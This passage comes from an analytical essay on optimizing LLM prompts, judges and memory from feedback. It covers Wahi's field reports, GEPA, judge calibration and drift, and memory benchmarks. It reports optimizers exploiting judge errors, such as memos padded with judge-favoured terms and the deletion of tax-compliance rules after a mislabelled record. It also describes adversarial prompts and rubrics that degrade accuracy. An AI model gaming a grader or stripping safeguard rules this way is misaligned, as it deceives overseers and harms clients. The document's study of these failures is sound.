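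Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording. That may go too far, because the same report describes a correct explanation that the judge had failed for lacking a standard phrase. Some of the explanations that passed after the change may have deserved to pass all along. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure the quality of explanations, so a lawyer would have to grade those from before and after the change to settle this.

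Wahi also gives no case counts. Getting both percentages from the same set of cases would require at least 65 cases, and no compliance suite has more than 19, so the two rates either cover different numbers of cases or pool several suites.

In a second incident, the optimizer acted on a wrong label. The import step that flipped some reviewers' decisions looked for a certain string in each record. If the string was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The system correctly flagged the gap, but the judge relied on the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. To fix this supposed mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the task prompt. Any other contract reviewed with that prompt would also have been checked without those rules.

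This meets all four conditions for adaptation. The edit made tax warnings less likely, which was the change requested in the feedback. It also turned a mistake in one record into a gap in the instructions for every contract.

A single author reported both incidents and cannot release the systems, so no one else can rerun them. The ten test suites have between 9 and 100 cases each, and most have fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from one run, and all the models belong to one family. The incidents show that such failures happen in real systems, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

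### Reading a prompt and predicting its effect

Some researchers see readability as an advantage of prompts over weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that an expert could find an outdated or unlawful entry in a playbook and delete it. In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi adds that a reader can spot copied test cases, commands to use outside tools and changes to the output format. These are real advantages, since nobody can open a file of weights and delete a single rule.

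A person can understand every word of a prompt and still not know what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, to search for prompts that lowered accuracy. The prompts had to keep the task description and the required answer format. The prompt it found added only a few sentences of harmless-looking trivia. With it, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have found the trivia pointless, but would hardly have expected it to lower accuracy so much.

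Wahi's field report gives less extreme examples from production systems. A reviewing model reads each proposed edit before the program applies it. Six times, an edit passed both this review and the automatic checks but then lowered the pass rate, in the worst case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Because the reviewer was a language model, the result is only indirect evidence about human readers.

An instruction's position in a prompt can matter as well as its content. In one system, four test cases timed out because the model kept trying to use tools it did not have. Adding an instruction to stop, below an older instruction to read a file, fixed two of them. Moving the new instruction to the top of the section and saying that it took priority fixed all four. Wahi credits both changes, but they were made together and tested on only four cases, so it is unclear which mattered more.

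A reviewer who reads only the finished prompt is also unlikely to notice what is missing. The prompt without its tax rules would have looked normal to anyone who hadn't seen the previous version, so reviewers need to see the changes too.

The prompt's text also doesn't show where a rule came from. Suppose the contract prompt includes a rule to flag initial terms longer than 24 months. The company's playbook may set that limit, or the optimizer may have inferred it from three failed cases whose terms happened to exceed 24 months. The wording would be identical, but only the playbook rule is likely to hold for new contracts. Wahi's reviewing model tries to tell the two apart, because no automatic check can.

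All of this is harder when the file is long. The file that collapsed in the AppWorld experiment held about 73,000 characters, assuming roughly four characters per token, and a reviewer would have had to check it again after every step.

### Limits on text and limits on behaviour

Wahi's program also limits the edits. It rejects a proposal that makes more than two changes to the instructions (five if a diagnosis has called for restructuring) or adds more than one example. It scans for instructions to open files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still loads and specifies the same output format. The reviewing model cannot override a rejection.

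These rules make it hard to copy the test suite into the prompt case by case. But they could still allow an added instruction to use terms the judge scores highly, since that takes only one change and no example or outside tool. They could also allow deleting the tax rules, which takes little more.

In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi explains why. A cap on length leaves a finite number of possible prompts but sets no useful limit on how far each one can move the model's outputs. The padded memos illustrate this. If a single line raises their share from 0.5% to 90%, the KL divergence from the old behaviour is at least

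0.9 ln(0.9/0.005) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.995) ≈ 4.44

One short line in a prompt can change the output distribution more than choosing the best of 200 drafts, which can shift it by at most 4.30 nats of KL divergence.

To limit how much a new prompt changes the system's behaviour, the company has to run the old and new prompts on the same contracts and compare the results. For example, it could count how often the system flags each type of clause under each prompt. If the new prompt lost the tax rules, tax warnings would probably fall sharply, and the company could see this from the counts without any labels. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the old warnings had been right.

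### What held-out cases can detect

Held-out cases are test cases that play no part in writing or choosing the prompt. GEPA's validation set isn't held out, because GEPA uses its scores to choose which prompts to keep, so Agrawal and colleagues keep a separate test set. Wahi's program splits each suite once, at the start. It never shows the held-out cases to the models that diagnose failures and write edits, and it records only the overall pass rate on those cases.

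Comparing training and held-out scores is a good way to detect memorization. A rule that fits only one training contract raises the training score and leaves the held-out score unchanged. Wahi's program issues a warning when only the training score rises.

The field report's best evidence comes from its largest suite, which has 100 cases. After optimization, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and would defend a claim of generalization on this suite alone.

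In whole cases, the gains are nine and two. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moves the result by up to one case, so a gain of two is not far above the noise. Suppose the new prompt made no difference and exactly two held-out results changed by chance. Both would be improvements a quarter of the time. The close match between the percentages adds little either, because with 19 cases the gain can only be a multiple of 5.3 points, and 10.5 is the nearest one to 11.1. The result is what a real improvement would look like, but it doesn't rule out luck. (The protocol in the report's appendix also caps held-out sets at eight cases, so this run must have used a different setting.)

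The other held-out sets have four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set. Larger sets would require many more tokens, since running the tests uses most of them. On the 100-case suite, the tests took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000.

Even a large held-out set would not have exposed the vocabulary exploit if the same judge had marked its cases. The deletion of the tax rules could also have gone undetected if the same import step had mislabelled the held-out cases. Catching these errors requires evidence independent of the judge and the import step, such as a lawyer's own marks on the new cases.

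Results on held-out cases are also weak evidence about kinds of work those cases don't include. IFBench, one of GEPA's benchmarks, has types of instruction in its final test that don't occur in the training data. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 1.7 points there, compared with 20.0 on HotpotQA, where the training and test questions come from the same collection. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the new instruction types may not explain the whole gap. Still, the contract company would learn more by holding out one whole type of agreement, or next month's contracts, than by holding out a random fifth of last month's.

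## Judge prompts revised from feedback

If the lawyer's marks show that the judge keeps passing padded memos, the obvious fix is to rewrite the judge's rubric. This can change the pipeline's output as well as its measurements, because the pipeline returns whichever draft the judge scores highest. A different draft can win even though no drafting call reads the rubric and the model wrote the same eight drafts from the same task prompt. *PReMISE* (2026), which audits judges and repairs their rubrics, counts the same model with a new rubric as a new judge, as does *TenetBench*.

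A lot can depend on this. In the five-output example, Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while Proxy B makes its one serious error on the most common output, a.

| Output | Probability in one draw | Task quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

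Suppose the company replaces A with B and leaves n at 8. The pipeline now returns output a unless none of the eight draws produces it, which has a probability of 0.5^8, or 0.4%. Task quality falls from 0.680 to about 0.003.

Wahi invented both scorers as an illustration and compares them as separate cases, not as versions of one judge. A real team would probably catch proxy B quickly, because half of any sample of ordinary drafts would expose it.

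The average score, meanwhile, rises from 0.776 to 0.900. Scoring both sets of winners with both proxies doesn't settle which is better:

| | Score from proxy A | Score from proxy B | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that A selects | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| Outputs that B selects | 0.003 | 0.900 | 0.003 |

Each version of a judge prompt is biased toward the outputs it was used to select, so scores from before and after a revision are not comparable. Only independent evidence of quality can show whether the revision helped.

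### A calibration loop

Calibrating a judge means bringing its scores closer to scores that people trust. In his field report, Wahi describes a loop for doing this:

1. Run the judge on items that already have reference scores.
2. Measure how well the two sets of scores agree.
3. Look for a pattern in the mismatches.
4. Edit the judge prompt and start again.

He uses two measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge gives the same score as the reference. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the two scores. If experts score three items 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 5, exact agreement is one in three and the MAE is (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1.

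The judge in this case rated 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5. The last column below gives the percentages as whole numbers of directories.

| Round | Change to the judge prompt | Exact agreement | MAE | Directories matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 | 25 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to counter generous scoring | 44.4% | 0.69 | 24 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 | 25 |
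| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 | 24 |
| 5 | Score caps for a leak common in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 | 23 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score, same rubric | 51.9% | 0.57 | 28 |

Four rounds of rubric edits did not improve the judge's agreement. Wahi then kept the rubric fixed and had the judge give its reasoning before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A score that comes first cannot depend on the reasoning that follows it, and the model tends to write reasoning that justifies the score it has already given. Wahi concludes that the output order constrains the judge, whereas the rubric is advice it can ignore.

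The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Round 6 gained five directories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. If exactly five results had changed, all five would have been improvements by chance one time in 32, and if exactly three had changed, one time in eight. The fall in MAE also favours the new order, but each figure comes from a single run. None of the six rounds combines the original rubric with the new order, so the earlier edits may have helped, but only once the judge reasoned first. Wahi calls replication on other model families the most valuable follow-up.

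Other experiments fit parts of his account. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges did worse on an easier test set when they had to give a verdict with no explanation. On a harder one, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports the claim that judges can ignore a rubric. Its experiment reversed the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the conversation and the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been true opposites.

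### What the judge is calibrated to

A model produced most of the reference scores in Wahi's loop. Senior engineers scored 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39. On those 39, a rise in the judge's agreement with the reference scores may mean that the judge has become more like that model rather than more like an engineer. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

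He also reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% exact agreement there (12 of 15) but only 51.9% on all 54 (28 of 54). If the 15 are part of the 54 and gave the same results, the judge agreed exactly on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which probably explains much of it. According to the limit for tuned settings, choosing the best of just six fixed prompts on 15 cases can inflate the result by up to 24 percentage points. But the 15 tuning directories appear to be the ones that engineers scored, with the model labeling the others, so some of the drop may come from the model's labels.

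In an early prototype of the loop, a broken rubric scored better on the metric than the one it replaced. The model that proposed edits had replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose, and the program that read its output found no scores and filled in a 3 every time without reporting an error. The human scores clustered closer to 3 than the judge's usual 4s and 5s did, so the MAE improved from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the empty rubric. A person found the error later.

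In the three-item example, a judge that scores everything 3 has an MAE of 0.67 against expert scores of 2, 3 and 4, lower than the working judge's 1. Yet it is useless for selection, because all eight memos tie and the pipeline picks one at random. In the five-output example, quality then drops back to 0.309, the level of a single draw.

### Agreement with labels and choice among drafts

A judge can also improve on valid calibration metrics without changing any selection. Suppose the company corrects proxy A's scores for b and c to equal task quality and leaves its scores for d and e unchanged. The MAE on ordinary drafts falls from 0.054 to 0.023, but the five outputs stay in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same outputs as before for every n. At n = 100, the scores of the returned outputs are still wrong by 0.66 on average. The company should therefore check the judge on the memos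 that best-of-n selects, as well as on a random sample of drafts.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a related gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer with the highest judge score gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

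Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied in about two-thirds of comparisons. Landesberg then changed the instructions to ask the same model which of two answers was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain that the judge captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

New instructions can greatly improve a judge, at least when they change the form of the judge's answer, as Wahi's reordering did. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these inflate the recovery rates. Landesberg also found that the advantage did not always hold when the judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget. Comparing every pair of eight memos takes 28 judge calls, while judging each memo separately takes eight.

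### Judge drift

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the cases it scores change. For example, a judge that agrees with lawyers about contracts in March may disagree with them in June because the contracts have changed. The paper treats revising the judge as routine maintenance and tests when and how to do so, and which past cases to use.

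The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, rated customer conversations with online-shop chatbots for bias, toxicity and misuse of personal details. Each run was a stream of 500 conversation turns. After each turn, the program received the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 5. It revised the judge prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the turns so far. By default, it drew on the turns since the last revision to write the new prompt and tested it on the batch before that.

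The revision methods included GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, and SIMBA, which adds rules and worked examples. A simpler method, rubric synthesis, has a stronger model write twelve candidate rubrics, tests them alongside the current one and keeps the best. Other methods keep the instructions unchanged and search for a good set of scored examples to put in the prompt.

The researchers induced drift by abruptly changing the mix of human scores after turn 214. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-nano on one of three kinds of stream. Each number is the median percentage reduction in MAE compared with never revising the prompt.

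| Revision method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric synthesis (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GEPA | 52.8 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| GEPA, then scored examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Scored examples only | 10.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |

Across all the streams and both judges, every method's advantage over the original prompt shrank after the shift. By the end, every method was again better than the original prompt, though most had a smaller advantage than before the shift. Over the whole stream in the table, the four methods reduced the error by 8% to 33%.

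The rubric method did best before the shift and worst just after it, when its judge was less accurate than one that nobody had revised. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialized, but they did not test this. The reported medians also imply that the unrevised GPT judge's error fell at the shift, from above 0.8 to about 0.6. So only the revised judges drifted in these streams, because they had adapted to cases that stopped coming. Testing each new prompt only on the previous batch may have made this worse, since a narrow rubric was never checked against older cases.

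Revising on a fixed schedule left the judge uncorrected for 50 turns after the shift. The researchers therefore tried revising whenever the average error over recent turns passed a threshold. With a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4, this lowered the overall MAE from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA (another table in the paper gives 0.55 for GEPA on the schedule). A slower trigger, with a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, did worse than the schedule for rubric synthesis. The 20-turn trigger also revised more often than the schedule, so part of its advantage may come from the extra revisions rather than their timing.

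No method was best in every case, and of the 23 configurations, only the small and medium versions of rubric synthesis gave an efficient trade-off between error and token use for both judges. Each condition had three runs, all on a single benchmark. The bigger limitation is that feedback arrived immediately and for every turn. The contract company could expect a lawyer's marks on one memo in fifty at best, two weeks late, so its error trigger would be slow to respond.

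### Criteria drift

People's grading standards can change too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that asks people to grade a model's outputs and then chooses automatic checks that agree with the grades. Nine professionals used it on the task of extracting names from 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

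Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but work out those criteria by grading. They call this criteria drift. The study was small and its tool used GPT-4, but the finding is about the people doing the grading, so newer models don't make it obsolete.

Criteria drift can make old labels in a calibration loop wrong. Suppose a lawyer fails every memo without clause numbers in March, but by June objects only when the clause is hard to find. A judge that matches her June labels will seem to have got worse when it is checked against the March ones. That comparison can't show whether the judge has drifted or the lawyer has changed her mind, but having her regrade a few of the March memos would.

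### Edits that pass the benchmark

A rubric edit can change a judge's verdicts on other kinds of work without changing its accuracy on the test cases. Ding, Pang and colleagues studied this in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), using judges that choose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They refined rubrics using one set of human preferences and measured accuracy on a different set.

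Rubrics found by deliberately searching for this flaw lowered accuracy on the second set by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness, while accuracy on the first set held up. In blind comparisons, people and language models tended to prefer the flawed rubrics, so reading a rubric is a poor safeguard against the flaw.

Refining a rubric only for accuracy carried a smaller risk. With the main judge model, rubrics refined this way on the first set lost between 1 and 5 points on the second in three of four comparisons, and gained 2 in the other. Giving the judge correct examples, taking a majority vote of three judges and testing on an additional benchmark usually reduced the losses but did not reliably remove them. In one comparison, the additional benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point loss. The contract company therefore needs to recheck a rubric refined on supply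 agreements before using it to score employment contracts.

### Co-adaptation, step by step

So far, only the judge has changed. In co-adaptation, the task prompt changes too. To extend the five-output example, suppose an optimizer can rewrite the task prompt so that any one output makes up half of all drafts, and it always picks the output the judge scores highest. After each rewrite, the company corrects the judge's score for the output being exploited, keeping n at 8.

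| Step | What changes | Average score | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet: original task prompt, proxy A | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 1 | The optimizer makes e half of all drafts | 0.999 | 0.102 |
| 2 | The company corrects the judge's score for e | 0.627 | 0.618 |
| 3 | The optimizer makes d half of all drafts instead | 0.919 | 0.402 |
| 4 | The company corrects the judge's score for d | 0.619 | 0.689 |

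The average score rises with each of the two exploits, even though quality falls, and drops with each of the two repairs, even though quality improves. A manager who saw only the scores would therefore make the wrong decision about all four changes.

At step 2, the judge is better than at the start, but the memos are worse because the task prompt still contains an instruction for e. With the original task prompt, the same judge would give a quality of 0.703. The instruction stays in the prompt until somebody deletes it or the optimizer replaces it.

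After step 4, the judge ranks all five outputs correctly, and the optimizer can raise the score only by making c, the best output, more common. That happens because the example has just two exploits and the company's repairs are perfect. A real model can write far more than five memos, and a real repair can introduce a new error, as the swap from proxy A to proxy B did.

### Revising or freezing the judge

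The best argument for freezing a judge is that it keeps scores comparable. If the rubric is the same in March and June, a higher score in June cannot come from a more lenient rubric. *TenetBench* froze its judge prompt for the length of a study, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) similarly uses RULERS, a method that applies a fixed human-written rubric through a frozen judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), RULERS stores the criteria in numbered versions that nobody can edit and requires the judge to cite evidence for each score. It then adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores. If that adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, it makes them easier to interpret without changing which draft scores highest.

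If a judge's prompt is frozen, an optimizer can keep exploiting the judge's errors. For example, an optimizer that has learned to pad explanations with terms the judge scores highly will be rewarded for it indefinitely. A frozen judge can also become less accurate if the contracts or the lawyers' criteria change.

The experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues are the most direct evidence for revising judge prompts, and they show a clear overall gain in agreement with human ratings. But those experiments did not use the judge's scores to select outputs or guide task prompts. Whether regular revision leads to better memos in a pipeline like the company's remains untested.

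For now, it is sensible to keep the judge fixed while an optimizer is running and revise it between runs, using labels that the optimizer has never influenced. The company can then give the old and new judges the same sets of eight drafts. When both judges pick the same memo, the revision doesn't change what the client sees. If they disagree on 12 contracts out of 100, the lawyer needs to read only 24 memos, the two picks for each of those contracts, before deciding which judge to keep.

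## Memory entries written by one call and read by another

Every line in the contract pipeline's task prompt takes up space in every drafting call, so a tip about one kind of renewal clause is better kept in the store of notes. A later call reads a note only if a search step selects it for the contract being drafted.

### The memory cycle

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, describe an agent with memory by four parts, (F, U, R, C). F is the language model, U updates the store, R searches it, and C builds the prompt. (These letters have nothing to do with task quality R or the stored state c.) When task x_t arrives and the store holds M_t, the agent goes through five steps:

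1. Retrieving: R_t = R(M_t, x_t) picks out the entries that seem relevant.
2. Placing in context: C_t = C(x_t, R_t) combines those entries with the task in one prompt.
3. Answering: ŷ_t = F(C_t) is an ordinary call to the model.
4. Writing: m_t = h(x_t, ŷ_t, f_t) turns the task, the answer and the feedback f_t into a new entry.
5. Storing: M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t) adds the entry, merges it with old ones, or deletes something to make room.

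M_t is part of the stored state c, and the last two steps are its update rule applied to the notes.

Wei and colleagues ran more than ten memory designs through this loop. The simplest of their own, ExpRAG, stores each task with its answer and whether the answer was right, then shows the model the most similar past cases. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on exam questions and tool-use tasks, the average score was 0.54 without memory and 0.59 with ExpRAG. Of eight earlier memory designs, four did worse than no memory, and the best reached 0.56. ExpRAG raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 0.55 to 0.70, but the score on one set of competition maths problems stayed at 0.17. The tests also supplied correct feedback on each answer, which the contract pipeline doesn't have.

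### One note in the contract pipeline

On Monday the company reviews a distribution agreement. Clause 12 sets a term of one year, but a schedule at the back renews it for three more years unless the client gives notice. The judge gives a 9 to the one draft out of eight that catches this, and a 6 or less to the others.

At the end of the review, another model call receives the contract, the drafts and the scores, and writes a note: "Distribution agreements: check the schedules for renewal terms. The main text may give only the first term." The program saves the note with its embedding, a list of numbers that a small model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

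Three weeks later a reseller agreement arrives. The program computes the agreement's embedding, finds the three notes with the closest embeddings, including Monday's, and pastes them into the drafting prompt under a heading such as "Lessons from earlier reviews". The drafting calls have no access to the distribution agreement, only to the two sentences in Monday's note.

Suppose a draft written without the note has a one-in-eight chance of finding a renewal term in the schedules. The chance that at least one of eight drafts finds it is then about 66%. If the note raises the rate to 80% per draft, at least one draft will almost certainly flag the term, and the judge can pick that draft. To check whether the note is responsible, the company can delete only that note and rerun the same contract, which applies the erase test to a single entry.

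The search can also miss a correct note when it would be useful. The same advice would help with an employment contract that has a bonus condition in its schedules, but the search probably won't retrieve the note because it is about distribution agreements.

### Lessons and skill files

The note is a distilled lesson, a short piece of advice without the episode behind it. A program could instead store the raw episode, with everything the model wrote and received during the attempt. Or it could store a skill file, a procedure that later calls follow and the system keeps revising.

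*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from completed tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without access to the correct answer. A second call then extracts several lessons, which are strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded and pitfalls to avoid if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The program adds the lessons to the store, never merging or deleting any, and retrieves them by embedding similarity.

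On WebArena's website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Storing raw successful attempts instead gave 42.1%, and storing successful workflows gave 44.1%. ReasoningBank raised the success rates of two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 points.

Ouyang and colleagues also combined lessons with repeated attempts. The agent made five attempts at each shopping task, and the call that wrote the lessons compared all five. Choosing the best of five raised success from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory and from 49.7% to 55.1% with it. With memory, the success rate of a single attempt picked at random also rose, to 53.0%, so comparing the attempts had produced more useful lessons, in addition to the benefit of having more attempts to choose from.

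*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Memento agent, stores each skill as a folder with a written description, prompts and helper scripts. A small trained network picks a skill for each task, and the language model carries it out. When an answer is wrong, one model call identifies the skill responsible and another rewrites its files. If a skill's success rate drops too low, the system restructures the skill or writes a new one. It tests each change on a generated test case and restores the old version if the new one fails.

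The researchers compared the full system with a version that could retrieve and run skills but never improve them. Both used Gemini 3.1 Flash.

| Test questions | Skills fixed | Skills revised |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web browsing and other tools), 65 questions | 52.3% | 66.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions), 342 questions | 17.9% | 38.7% |

The second result is stronger. The agent answered about 71 more questions correctly, and it often reused a skill refined on one biology question for another. The gain on GAIA is about nine questions. In a case study there, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved, because no test question was similar enough, so it is hard to credit that gain to the skills. *Memento-Skills* also reports that accuracy on GAIA's training questions rose from 65.1% to 91.6%, but the agent was retrying the same questions after a judge had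 compared its earlier answers with the correct ones.

### An experiment that scores each task before learning from it

Retries make many memory results hard to interpret. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a study from Apple and UC San Diego, avoid the problem by scoring each task before the system has learned anything from it. They used 109 tasks in four environments:

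- 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library, which the agent had to fix so that the library's tests passed
- 21 tasks in AppWorld that mainly involve its file system
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a laboratory that the agent operates by typing commands
- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database

The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, made 16 attempts at each task with its memory and weights fixed, and its score was the share that succeeded. The system could store an attempt or update the weights only after this scoring. A second round of attempts at the same task supplied more experience but didn't count toward the score. The researchers ran every method on five random orders of each environment's tasks to reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky order.

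The memory held raw episodes. Before each new task, the program pasted earlier attempts into the prompt, including what the environment had returned and how the grader had marked the result. Space was limited to 75,776 tokens, and there were four policies for filling it. Two stored the highest-scoring attempt from every round, even if it had failed. The other two stored at most one attempt per task, and only if it had succeeded. Within each pair, one policy deleted the oldest attempts when space ran out, and the other stopped adding new ones.

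The study also tested GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the GEPA comparison. After each round, GRPO trains a small set of added weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. These weights persist from task to task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What carries over from earlier tasks | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
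|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Best attempts, oldest deleted | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Successes only, oldest deleted | 35.1 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Best attempts, adding stops | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Successes only, adding stops | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Successes only, adding stops, with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

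With frozen weights, pasting old attempts into the prompt raised mean success from 28.8% to as much as 49.4%. This result is well supported, since both policies that stored only successes beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The ranking of the four policies is less certain, because the best two differ by 1.5 points and one of them has a standard error of 2.1 points.

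The extra 2.2 points from adding GRPO to the best policy are also uncertain. Under three of the policies, GRPO helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations, and a fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about one time in eight. The evidence for GRPO is stronger under the weakest policy, which stored the best attempts until space ran out. GRPO added 6.3 points there and helped in all 20 combinations. A second training method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, did slightly worse than no adaptation when used alone.

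GRPO may also have had too little data. Memory can help on the next task, while training usually needs many examples. On the database, where the agent had twice as many tasks as elsewhere, GRPO alone did about as well as the best memory policy.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Agents with memory explored their environments less. In AppWorld, the agent without memory consulted the apps' API documentation on every task, but with memory these lookups fell almost to zero over successive tasks. Agents with memory also read less of the xarray code and surveyed the ScienceWorld rooms less often. Successful attempts became shorter too, so giving up less often doesn't fully explain the reduction.

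Some of what the agent learned was quite general. On xarray, storing the best attempts until space ran out raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%, even though bug fixes there are so long that the memory held only about three earlier tasks by the end. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved memories between environments, stored attempts from AppWorld, ScienceWorld or the database each improved results on xarray, where none of their facts applied. They may have helped just as examples of finishing a task within the turn limit, because many xarray attempts without memory ran out of turns. However, memories from other environments made AppWorld results worse.

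The gain on AppWorld may overstate how much memory helps with new tasks. The 21 tasks come from seven templates with three variants each, so an agent late in the sequence had often already stored a successful attempt at a nearly identical task.

On the database, each repair depends on the data, so the agent should test it with a trial query before submitting it. The agent with memory increasingly skipped this step. In one sequence, it ran no trial query in any of its 16 attempts at the last task, whereas the agent without memory always ran one. Success still rose slightly over the whole sequence, but so did the number of wrong submissions. The stored attempts contained good repairs, and the model seems to have treated the repair as something it could write down directly.

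Adding GRPO gradually brought the trial queries back, while lookups elsewhere stayed low. The agent also became more likely to rerun the same test after editing xarray code and to read back the result of its actions in AppWorld. This may be because GRPO rewards whatever works on the current task, including a check that the stored examples had left out. But the researchers never forced or blocked the checks, so the effect of the checks on success is unknown. On another database task, a version that always ran a trial query succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts, while a version that never ran one succeeded in 6.

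For one task order, Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a test similar to the erase test, removing either the memory or the GRPO training from final agents that had both. On xarray, under the policy that stored best attempts until space ran out, the full agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, the trained weights without the memory in 32.1%, and the memory with the original weights in 23.6%. The full agent did better than either part alone in every environment. The agent had already seen these tasks, so the test shows where the ability was stored but not how well it carries over to new tasks.

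The experiment had no shuffle test. A stored AppWorld attempt contains the apps' documentation whether or not the grader passed it, so part of the gain would probably remain if the grades were random. Under the four conditions, that part wouldn't count as adaptation to feedback.

### Raw history compared with memory systems

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only raw episodes, so they can't say whether lessons would have worked better. They chose raw episodes partly because of an earlier benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), whose abstract reports that keeping the whole history "outperforms systems dedicated to memory management".

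The benchmark has six kinds of task, each a sequence with a hidden regularity to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and loses points for each query it runs. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables.

To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question. The normalized gain is

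(average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

A system that averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has achieved 25% of the possible improvement. The reward column below instead measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without history.

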